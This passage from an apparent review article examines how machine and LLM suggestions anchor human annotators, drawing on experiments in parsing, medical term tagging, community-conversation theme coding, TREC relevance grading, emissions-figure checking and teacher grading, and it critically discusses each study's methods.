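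Annotators with no other help got the head and relation right for 95.0% of words when correcting the parser's output and 94.5% when starting from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, although two of the four annotators were each faster without the parser in one of the set-ups. Agreement was higher among annotators who corrected the parser's output. Mikulová and colleagues accept that the parser's influence on the annotators may explain this, but point out that accuracy did not suffer.

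This is a better design than Marcus and colleagues had, and it makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely, at least with a good parser, but it can't rule out a loss of about half a point. The reference labels also depended partly on the parser. To make them, the researchers compared four annotations of each text, two of which had started from the same parser output, and the people who had written the guidelines settled the differences. If both annotators who started from the parser output left an error in place and the other two got it right, the error would still come up for a decision, but two seemingly independent annotations would support it.

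The experiment also does not contradict Berzak and colleagues' main finding. Mikulová and colleagues did not compare two parsers on each other's corrected output, so the Czech labels could have contained parser-specific bias that went undetected. Corrected labels can be as accurate as labels made from scratch and still contain different mistakes.

Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025), in *Pre-annotation Matters*, tried to prevent a single tool from influencing every annotator. No parser existed for Alsatian, a group of Germanic dialects, so they used tools trained on German and related dialects, along with an LLM. For each sentence, they chose tools at random and gave each of the two annotators output from a different one. This made agreement between the annotators less likely to come from a shared suggestion.

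The tools got 77 to 89% of the parts of speech right but only 45 to 60% of the heads and relations. The two annotators, both native speakers with master's degrees in linguistics, changed far more of the poor suggestions than of the good ones and reached high agreement with each other. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that annotators adapted their effort to the quality of the suggestions and did not accept them uncritically. That is encouraging, but annotators who overlook a fair number of errors would still make more changes to worse suggestions. The study had no baseline of annotation without suggestions, as the paper acknowledges, and the final labels came from discussions between the same two annotators, so it can't show whether the suggestions biased those labels. Bernhard and colleagues suspect some overreliance on the part-of-speech tags, which looked good enough to leave alone.

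### Terms that the model missed

The grammar experiments left little room for omission errors because every word needed a label. Fort and Sagot mention Fort's 2009 work on marking names in text, where annotators favoured what the machine had already marked and overlooked names it had missed.

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured how automated suggestions affect annotators. Their 18 participants had clinical training, and most were senior medical students. They had to highlight every medical term in hospital notes and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. An ambiguous term such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

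In the first stage, participants found the terms themselves. Some then saw a list of ten possible concepts for each term they highlighted, and could search for others. The list cut the typical time per label from six seconds to three without reducing overall accuracy. When the list lacked the right concept because the term was hard for the software, participants usually realised this and searched. When the researchers had removed a correct concept that the software would normally have found, participants searched less often, and they found and correctly labelled 53% of the terms, compared with 76% for the other groups. Participants seem to have learned when the software tended to fail, and to have been less alert to failures elsewhere.

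In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the software had already highlighted about three quarters of the terms and filled in a concept for each. Participants handled the wrong concepts fairly well. The typical participant left 17% of them unchanged, though one left 8% and another 58%. Ten people accepted "persistence", in the sense of mental perseverance, as the label for a patient's persistent cough. Some participants also saw highlights on text that was not a medical term, and they kept a third of these on average.

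The larger effect was on the terms that the software had not highlighted. Participants with suggestions found a median of 58% of them, while those without suggestions found 74%. For compound terms, the figures were 31% and 64%. Only three people worked without suggestions at this stage, so the comparison between groups is weak on its own. But Levy and colleagues also compared participants with their own earlier work. Those who had suggestions found 12% fewer terms of this kind on average than in the first stage, and only one of them improved. Those still without suggestions found 4% more.

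Participants did not notice the change. In the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said the suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One person, who had gone from marking 63% of these terms to marking 37%, reported making sure to check for unannotated parts. Neither this decline nor the tendency to accept wrong labels was related to how well people had done in the first stage, so hiring better annotators might not have helped.

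Omission errors like these are easy to miss in a project's overall figures. Participants with suggestions found slightly more terms in total than people working alone, because the software marked many common terms that people sometimes overlook. But they missed more of the terms that the software couldn't find, which are the examples a model needs to improve. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat the terms its predecessor missed as non-terms.

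People still add labels when software has marked the text first. *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* covers how genes affect responses to drugs. Even by a lenient standard, the software had marked only 64% of the items in the final dataset, so annotators must have added the rest. We can't tell from that figure how many more items they would have found in unmarked text, because the final dataset also lacks anything that both the software and the annotators missed.

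### Suggestions for beginners

Students with no annotation experience might be expected to gain the most from suggestions and to be the easiest to mislead. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind *Bias in the Loop*) tested this with 21 social science students. They labelled German tweets as supporting government measures against COVID-19, opposing them, commenting on them neutrally or unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw labels from a language classifier trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw labels from a classifier that also began to learn from each student's own labels halfway through.

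On 60 tweets with known expert labels, unaided students were right 71% of the time, students with the fixed classifier 91%, and students with the changing classifier 83%. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48, 0.78 and 0.65. However, the 60 tweets came from the 200 used to build the classifier. The fixed classifier labeled 97% of the 60 correctly, so students using it would have scored 97% by accepting every suggestion. Its accuracy on tweets it had not learned from was only 68%. The test shows that students mostly follow good suggestions, but it provides little evidence of how they would do with a classifier that is wrong a third of the time.

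The new tweets had no expert labels for comparison, so Tilman Beck and colleagues looked at how often students accepted the suggestions. In the group with the fixed classifier, the rate stayed near 72%, and students often corrected the classifier's most common mistake, labeling unrelated tweets as comments. The researchers take this as a sign that students remained critical. The steady rate suggests that students did not come to trust the classifier more over time, but it can't show whether they rejected the right labels.

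Unaided students labelled 40% of the new tweets as unrelated and 35% as comments, while students with the fixed classifier labelled 33% as unrelated and 42% as comments. This difference is in the direction of the classifier's usual mistake, as would be expected from one-way drift. Some of it may be chance, because each group had only seven students, who labelled different tweets. The classifier's suggestions may even have improved the labels, since the experts called just 27% of their tweets unrelated, but the new tweets had no expert labels to check against.

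### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the tool explains some of the disagreement. The Czech parser got about 91% of words right in earlier tests, compared with about 82% for the parsers that Berzak and colleagues used, so it gave annotators fewer errors to copy. But a better tool can also make people less careful. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), 54 online workers sorted questions from a phone company's customers into 21 categories. Unaided workers were right 72% of the time. Workers scored 79% with a weak model, whose top suggestion was right 44% of the time, and 78% with a stronger model, whose top suggestion was right 59% of the time.

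The stronger model did not help more, because workers followed 26% of its wrong suggestions and only 11% of the weak model's. Multiplying these rates by how often each model was wrong shows that errors matching the model's made up about 11% of all labels in the strong-model group and 6% in the weak-model group. Since total errors were nearly equal, about half of the mistakes made with the stronger model matched the model's, compared with under a third for the weaker one. Some workers would have made the same mistakes unaided, so not all of these were copied. Still, the pattern resembles Fort and Sagot's result for their stronger annotator, whose errors became more like the tagger's, but no more numerous, when the tagger was good. Desmond and colleagues suspect that the weak model made workers wary because it was often confidently wrong.

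Training is a weaker explanation. Fort and Sagot's weaker annotator gained more than the stronger one, and they cite work on Hindi and Bangla in which untrained annotators were more easily influenced than trained ones. But the students in Berzak and colleagues' experiment had months of practice and were still drawn towards the parsers' output, and Levy and colleagues found no link between skill and susceptibility. Training probably helps people recognise a wrong label when they examine it, but it may do less to make them examine a plausible label or search a paragraph the software left unlabelled.

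How researchers scored quality matters at least as much. Several of the favourable results rely on reference labels connected in some way to the suggestions: the Penn benchmark and its tagger both drew on the Brown Corpus, half the annotations behind the Czech reference labels began as parser output, and the German classifier had already been trained on the correct labels for the test tweets. Each connection makes it easier for a corrected suggestion to count as right. These connections don't prove that the gains were false, and the time savings don't depend on reference labels. But the experiment that used blind judges and compared labels from different starting points was also the one that found a clear loss of quality.

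## Annotation experiments with suggestions from language models

A parser must be trained on annotated sentences before it can suggest annotations, but an LLM can work from a written description of the categories, so a team can get suggestions for themes it has only just defined. Many of these themes call for interpretation, such as whether a speaker's story shows trust in a community organisation. A reviewer can't look up the answer, as they could look up an emissions figure in a table, so they may keep a suggestion simply because it is plausible.

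### The New York and Boston conversations

Schroeder and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they collected data, including that suggestions would make people faster. For the 200 New York passages, they compared the unaided group with three groups who saw GPT-4's labels. One group saw the labels already highlighted, one saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", and one saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B. Two more groups, one unaided and one with GPT-4's list, labelled 200 passages from conversations held in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, using a separate set of 41 themes.

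Five people labelled each passage in every group, and nobody worked in more than one group. A theme normally counted if at least three of the five chose it. Most people labelled 20 passages, which took 35 minutes on average.

The preprint reports 410 annotators, but the conference abstract by Schroeder and colleagues gives 350. The planned number was probably 350, since that is exactly seven groups of 50 people, who would produce 7,000 sets of labels at 20 passages each. The researchers reassigned some of the work, so 410 is probably the better count of participants.

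### How far the labels moved

For each passage, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of the model's suggested labels that the crowd had also chosen. The averages for the New York passages were as follows.

| What annotators saw | At least 3 of 5 chose the label | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
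| Llama's suggestions | 65% | 53% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's labels. Unanimous choices were most common with the pre-highlighted labels, at 38%. The measure excludes any labels that people added themselves, so five people didn't necessarily agree completely on 38% of the passages.

Majority voting magnifies this kind of influence, so a moderate effect on each annotator can produce a very large shift in the final labels. Suppose each of five annotators, deciding separately, has a 45% chance of choosing a theme without help and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of them choose it rises from 41% to 84%. The suggestion could change only a quarter of individual decisions and still change the majority decision for about four in ten suggested labels. This calculation is only a rough guide because real themes vary in how obvious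 they are.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference and did not put them off. Those who were told rated the suggestions about as helpful as the other groups did, and the crowd's overlap with GPT-4 stayed within the same narrow range. Some people who saw the plain heading may have guessed that software had produced the tags, which would make the two groups more alike.

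The display seems to have mattered more for unanimity. With pre-highlighted labels, an annotator who does nothing agrees with the model. People who saw a list had to find each theme in the form and select it, yet a majority also chose over 80% of GPT-4's labels. So reluctance to click can't be the main explanation for their agreement with the model. Small changes to a form can affect labels even without a model. A thesis by Jacob Beck reports that annotators labelled hate speech differently when the questions were split across two screens.

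The shift made the models look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score, with 1 being perfect. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are also in the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. If a model gives a theme to 20 passages and the reference gives it to 10, with nine in common, precision is 45%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.6.

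GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 over the 20 themes when scored against the unaided crowd's labels, and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison. The gain varied a lot by theme. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education and support, but on hopes for life after the pandemic it was already 0.81 and did not change.

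These scores can't show whether people copied the suggestions or labeled better because of them, since a suggestion could also help people notice a theme they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues also did not score each model on labels influenced by the other, as Berzak and colleagues did with parsers, so we don't know how much of the gain was specific to the model that made the suggestions. Some of it may not have been, because the two models averaged 0.62 when scored against each other, so each was closer to the other than to the unaided crowd.

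One theme shows how this could change a social scientist's findings. It covers people who mention data, research or evidence when deciding whether to get vaccinated. The unaided crowd found four such passages, and the crowd with GPT-4's list found 19. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a speaker has to mention a particular study or can just say they looked into it. But the unaided crowd's labels would give a health department the impression that evidence mattered in 2% of speakers' passages, while the other crowd's labels would suggest almost 10%.

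### Experts and repeat annotators

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that paid online workers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject. For *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) worked with four experts in international policy. The material was hour-long interviews about AI policy in India, and the model was again a version of GPT-4.

The experts first identified the topics covered in the interviews. Two of them received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts marked up with those topics, and two worked without help. The pair with the list mostly merged or deleted its topics and ended up with 12 between them, compared with 27 for the unaided pair. Each expert read a different interview, so the material may explain some of the gap.

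All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up little of the transcripts. A missing topic is a serious omission because nobody can assign passages to it.

Next, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on the page, and each interview went to one aided and one unaided expert. The figures below show each expert's agreement with GPT-4, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement.

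| Interview | Expert working alone | Expert with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.6 | 84.4 |
| 6 | 50.2 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 29.0 | 70.7 |
| 8 | 59.6 | 68.9 |

The average rose from 43.9 to 71.5. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, and the effect has the same direction in all four interviews. Its size is much less certain. The gaps are 48 and 42 points on interviews 5 and 7, where one pair of experts swapped roles, but only 12 and 9 points on interviews 6 and 8, where the other pair did. The paper reports an extremely small chance that the difference is accidental, but that calculation counts every paragraph as a separate piece of evidence. There were only four experts, and two of them account for most of the effect, so the calculation is weak evidence of how a typical expert would behave.

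The experts talked through their reasoning as they worked. Those given suggestions questioned GPT-4's broad labels at first, then grew more comfortable with them and felt that many matched their own thoughts. This could be a sensible response to a model that proved useful, but anchoring would feel the same to the experts, because a person who has already seen a label can't easily tell whether they would have thought of it.

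In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) studied the same annotators over two rounds of labelling social media comments about housing. The annotators labelled how worried each writer was, what affected the price of housing, and what the writer thought was making matters better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected an LLM's labels in the second.

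Annotators agreed much more in the second round. The mix of labels also changed, as did the labels that tended to appear together. Because the same people did both rounds, the change can't be explained by one group having stricter readers. The comments might have differed between rounds in a way that caused it, but the LLM's own labels showed no similar change. Practice is harder to rule out, since everyone did the unaided round first and people who label together for a while may converge anyway. Having half the annotators start with suggestions would have helped. Francis and colleagues see the convergence as an erosion of human subjectivity, which is a loss if a project wants to record how differently people read the same comment. A project that wants one consistent set of categories might welcome it.

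### Speed and confidence

Annotators in the New York experiment took longer with suggestions than without them. Unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per passage, compared with 66 for those with pre-highlighted labels, about 78 for those with GPT-4's lists, and 91 for those with Llama's list. In Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds.

These comparisons overstate the time people took with suggestions, because people who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were. For the New York passages, pre-highlighting saved time only if the rating took more than 12 seconds, and GPT-4's lists saved time only if it took more than about 24 seconds. A quick rating shouldn't take that long, so a large saving is unlikely, but we can't conclude from the experiment that suggestions slow people down.

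Choi and colleagues reported that their experts averaged 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them, though that average covers only three people. One went from 110 to 130, while another went from 87 to 330. A fourth expert worked more slowly with suggestions, but the researchers left out that expert's times because interruptions had disrupted the work. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which describes a tool for marking opinions about particular features of a product or service, also reported a significant time saving on a small task with suggestions from Gemma 3, a Google model.

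Length may explain some of the difference. The New York passages averaged under 600 characters and take well under a minute to read, and a list of suggestions adds more to consider. In an hour-long interview with 20 possible topics, suggestions can save a lot of searching. But people also save time when they check less. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the fastest aided expert agreed with GPT-4 less than the other three did, so working faster did not always mean accepting suggestions uncritically, at least in this tiny group.

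In New York, every group of annotators that saw suggestions gave higher ratings for how well they understood the task, how confident they were in their answers, how well they understood the community, and how well they could explain its concerns. The increases were small to moderate. In Boston, three of the four ratings rose.

Schroeder and colleagues also gave each person two test questions to check whether they were still paying attention. About 12% of the answers were wrong, and suggestions made no significant difference. This rules out a collapse in attention but little else, because the researchers had chosen questions that nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on without help. A person could answer these easily and still accept whatever the model proposed for an ambiguous passage. If a project manager asks annotators whether the suggestions are helping, they will probably say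 yes, but their greater confidence is not evidence of better labels.

### Judging search results

TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, allowed a larger study of assisted labelling. The US standards agency NIST runs it and trains the assessors who judge the results. In 2024, 19 teams submitted ranked lists of passages in answer to real questions typed into Bing. Assessors graded the passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to answering the question). These grades are the reference labels used to rank the systems.

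Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of producing the grades:

- For 27 questions, assessors graded everything in the usual way.
- For 29 others, a tool based on GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered irrelevant. Assessors graded the rest without seeing the tool's grades.
- For another 30, the tool removed passages in the same way, and assessors saw what was left sorted by the tool's grade.
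- For all 301 questions in the test, the tool also graded the passages by itself.

The two assisted methods differ only in whether people saw a suggestion, which is the comparison needed to detect anchoring. But each method covered different questions, and the assessors chose which ones to take, so some of the differences in results may come from the questions.

Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the competing systems by the tool's grades and by the assessors' grades, then measured how similar the rankings were. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average score for single questions, based on the top 20 results, was 0.55 when assessors worked in the usual way, 0.62 when the tool had filtered the passages, and 0.72 when assessors also saw its grades. They think the visible grades acted as an anchor. The rise from 0.62 to 0.72 fits that explanation, but differences between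 the questions could also produce it.

When the researchers averaged the scores over all the questions, the similarity was 0.87 to 0.89 with every method. They conclude that having people correct the tool's grades has no obvious benefit over using the tool alone. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the best search system, but it doesn't show that the grades were equally good. If assessors become more generous to every system by the same amount, all the scores rise but the order stays the same. A ranking can hide this kind of shift, which would matter to someone who wanted to know how often a system returned a useful passage.

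Assessors were generally stricter than the tool. With the usual method, they gave one of the top two grades to an average of 84 passages per question, while the tool gave them to 110. When assessors could see the tool's grades, the averages were 69 for assessors and 71 for the tool. The gap was also small when assessors saw only the filtered passages and no grades (69 and 68), so anchoring may not explain why it closed. Either those questions were less prone to disagreement or the filtering itself changed how people graded.

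In a companion study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), NIST assessors judged whether sentences in AI-written answers had full, partial or no support from the passages they cited. On 22 questions, assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with them for 56% of the sentences. On 14 other questions, they could see GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 72%. The two conditions again used different material, but the increase resembles what Schroeder and colleagues found when they controlled for that difference.

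### Whether the model's labels were better

People working alone make mistakes too, so the move towards an LLM's labels may have been an improvement. An annotator who has to consider 20 themes for every passage will miss some. Perhaps 19 passages in New York were about basing decisions on data, and the unaided crowd overlooked most of them. *WhoSaidIt*, in which annotators labelled over 10,000 items, found cases where an LLM noticed clues that the annotators had missed. In one, the LLM took a remark in Italian that something did not look vegetarian as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

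Crowdworkers may also be a poor standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 crowdworkers with LLMs and other human annotators. On both easier and harder tasks, the LLMs agreed with the other annotators about as well as those annotators agreed among themselves. The crowdworkers agreed less with the other annotators. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who grade long answers alone interpret the instructions differently and overlook relevant details, and that people who correct a model's grades end up rubber-stamping them.

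A stronger test is to have someone judge the labels without knowing who made them. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) did this with 2,560 messages that teachers had sent on an AI platform for schools. Three trained people and five LLMs each sorted the messages using 72 codes. On a measure of how many codes two sets had in common, pairs of people scored 0.52 and human-LLM pairs scored 0.30. An independent expert then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their origin and showed almost no preference, choosing the human set 51.5% of the time and the LLM's 48.5%. A researcher who had treated the human codes as correct would have concluded that the LLMs were worse. For several codes, the expert preferred the LLM's reading to a habit that the human coders shared.

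So low agreement with people is weak evidence that a model is wrong, and GPT-4's F1 of 0.47 in the New York experiment does not show that it labelled badly. But the result depends on one expert, and the people and LLMs that tied were working separately, so we can't infer what happens when people see the LLM's codes first.

Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed and asked another person to judge them from scratch. When the assessor had worked alone, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. When the assessor had seen GPT-4o's answer and overruled it, the figures were 52% and 37%. If the new judge was right, assessors who changed the model's answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. The assessors had often missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of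 a passage.

This is good evidence of underreliance, but it can't rule out overreliance on the same task. An assessor who accepts a wrong suggestion agrees with the model, so that case never enters a sample of disagreements. To find such cases, the researchers would also have needed to recheck some of the 72% of cases where assessors and GPT-4o agreed. They also relied on a single judge. The judge chose full support for half of the sample, while GPT-4o chose partial support for about half and the assessors chose no support for nearly half. The three seem to have applied rather different standards for support.

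Asking another LLM to break the tie does not help much. When Thakur and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 405B, it sided with GPT-4o far more strongly than the human judge did. Models may agree because they are right or because they share the same tendencies. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that LLMs agreed more with one another than with manual labels. It also found that choosing the model with the best F1 score did not bring the results of a later analysis closer to those from manual labels, and for individual concepts it tended to push them further away. A model can get more labels right and still distort the later analysis if its remaining errors all lean in one direction.

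To test whether suggestions improved the New York labels, researchers could take the passages where the aided and unaided crowds disagreed and show both sets of labels, in random order, to several people who had seen neither. Community workers who wrote the themes would be natural judges, and they had already labelled passages from the same conversations. Berzak and colleagues' judges made a similar comparison for grammar and mostly preferred the labels that had not started from a parser's output. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used a simpler check, in which an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. After allowing for chance, the expert's agreement with individual annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the annotators themselves. This makes the crowd's majority a more credible baseline than one would expect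 from the annotators' disagreement.

The models in the main experiments, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now well behind the best available. Newer models should make fewer plain errors, such as missing the end of a sentence, which strengthens the case for accepting their suggestions on tasks like checking citations. But reviewers could also become less watchful for the errors that remain, as they did with the stronger model in Desmond and colleagues' experiment. More capable models won't necessarily resolve disagreements between reasonable readers about themes like mistrust or hope.

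## Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions

When readers can reasonably disagree about a label, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer who keeps the model's choice has relied on it too much. Researchers have avoided this problem by planting deliberately wrong suggestions on items with a known answer, including mammograms, company reports, school marks and simulated tissue samples. A reviewer who accepts one of these suggestions has made a mistake, but not necessarily because they trusted the model.

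### Why checkers accept what they are shown

Long before they used AI, survey researchers knew that checkers miss errors. In dependent verification, the checker can see the original result. For example, one worker might sort survey answers into categories, and a second worker reviews those categories. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that these second workers miss at least half of the errors.

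Fieldworkers who update a list of homes for a survey also tend to leave its errors in place. Lyberg and colleagues found that fieldworkers added only 81% of the homes missing from the list. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* describes an experiment in which they tended neither to add missing homes nor to delete ones that didn't belong. The second person can instead work without seeing the first result, but Lyberg and colleagues note that this costs more, is harder to organise and produces errors of its own.

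In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues apply four principles from this research to people who check an AI's suggestions:

1. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it.
2. They use rules of thumb. If the first few suggestions are good, they may assume that the rest are good too.
3. Their feelings about a source, such as liking it or thinking it competent, can override their reasoning.
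4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume there is a reason for a figure that is really a random slip.

Beck and colleagues could test predictions drawn from the first three principles. They did not test the fourth because they had no way to observe what people assumed about the system.

### Checking emissions figures

For the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, they saw a figure for a particular year and type of emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether it was correct. Beck and colleagues varied three things at random, each with two versions, which made eight groups (a 2×2×2 design):

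- Workers who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or could simply move on.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers either could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, or had no such offer.

Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and only these counted towards the results.

How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors in the digits, such as two confused numerals, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for another year or type of emissions. Some errors could be recognised only by applying the rules about which figures count. Although these rules were at the bottom of every screen, workers caught 31% of such errors, compared with the half they would have caught by guessing at random.

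Lack of knowledge probably explains many of the rule-based errors that workers missed. The AI's figure for a BlackBerry table was correct, but to confirm this, workers needed to understand two different ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure, although anyone simply deferring to the AI would have done so. Workers also missed about one in five of the digit and wrong-cell errors, which are better evidence of careless checking because anyone who compared the figure with the table could have found them.

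Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, 54 and 55 seconds on average.

### When correcting takes work

Workers who had to enter a correct figure after rejecting the AI's figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, as the first principle predicts. The abstract presents this as a warning that requiring corrections reduces engagement and increases the acceptance of errors. In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report the result more neutrally, as fewer corrections and more wrong suggestions accepted.

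However, workers who had to correct the figures they rejected were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66% for workers who could simply reject a figure. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, which more than made up for it. The advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent, so it may not be real. But the experiment provides no evidence that requiring corrections made the reviewed data worse overall.

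The balance would probably be even more favourable with a more accurate model. If the requirement raised undercorrection by 3 percentage points, overcorrection must have fallen by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2, because four of the figures were wrong and three were right. With the same changes and a model that was right 95% of the time, reviewers would let through about 0.15 more errors per 100 suggestions and wrongly reject about eight fewer correct ones.

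Rejections may have fallen for reasons besides saving effort. A person who has to find a better figure may look through the table and realise there isn't one. That would be a benefit of the extra work, but the experiment can't separate it from reluctance to type.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes

Seeing three right or three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to later decisions. This seems to count against the second principle, and against Desmond and colleagues' suspicion that a poor model makes people wary. But it was a weak test of first impressions. Everyone then saw seven more figures, over half of them wrong, so workers who had started with three right ones soon had reason to change their minds. The early errors could also only make workers suspicious if they noticed them.

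The bonus did not improve accuracy either. One worker in ten received £0.75, an average of 7.5 pence per worker on top of the £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Alternatively, workers may already have been trying hard, in which case no payment could have made up for the knowledge they lacked.

Attitudes towards AI and automation predicted performance best. People who had expressed more negative views in an earlier survey accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics make better reviewers.

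AI sceptics may have done better at the task for other reasons, such as reading more carefully, because the researchers measured attitudes and did not assign them. The researchers also had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers. The rest joined after just 39% of the people surveyed had returned for the task, and they performed much like the survey participants who were more favourable to AI.

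The larger problem for anyone choosing reviewers is that most of the scored figures were wrong, so the experiment favoured suspicious reviewers. A reviewer who is better at catching errors isn't necessarily more accurate, because they may also reject more correct suggestions. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 25%. On the experiment's seven figures, the sceptic would score about 73% and the enthusiast 69%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the sceptic would score about 70% and the enthusiast 75%.

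### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

The third principle concerns feelings about the source. Researchers can test it more directly by showing everyone the same suggestion and changing only who supposedly made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher read one student's exercise, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithm. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. For others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured its distance from the fair mark, which they call the grading fairness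 gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3. The average gaps were as follows.

| Error in the suggested mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The headline result, a 22% larger gap, is based on an estimate of 0.30 points that adjusts for teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are modest on a ten-point scale, but these teachers were professionals who had the marked answers in front of them and only needed to count.

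For the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, they found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. If teachers correct a machine's generous mistakes as readily as a colleague's but leave more of its harsh ones uncorrected, students as a group will end up with lower marks, even if the machine errs equally often in both directions.

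The experiment shows only how much more or less teachers deferred to the 5 when they thought an algorithm had produced it. It does not measure how strongly the 5 anchored them, because every teacher saw that mark and there was no unaided baseline. The 5 presumably influenced teachers under both labels, so they could have been strongly anchored even if the label had made no difference.

The explanation for the asymmetry is also uncertain. After marking, teachers rated the source on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect for harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks.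 Some teachers may also have used the ratings to justify a mark they had already given.

The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups may be due to chance. General distrust of AI did not offer much protection, as the effect appeared even though the teachers were, on average, mildly opposed to letting AI mark work and thought it somewhat unethical.

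### When people trust the human label more

Other experiments have found that an AI label makes people more sceptical. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical training read answers to health questions, half written by health professionals and half by GPT-4o. The researchers labelled answers as human-authored or AI-generated regardless of who had written them, and no one saw the same answer with both labels.

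On a scale of 1 to 5, people's trust in answers averaged 3.80 when the answers were labeled as human and 3.67 when they were labeled as AI. But people preferred the AI's writing, rating GPT-4o's answers 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62, averaged across labels. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the text more often when the answer was labeled as AI, and at the label more often when it was labeled as human. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of the answers labeled as AI.

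This doesn't contradict the result from Greece, because Sun and colleagues measured trust and did not ask anyone to find or correct an error. The teachers also rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague but corrected less of its harsh error, so people's stated opinions of a source may not reliably predict how often they overrule it.

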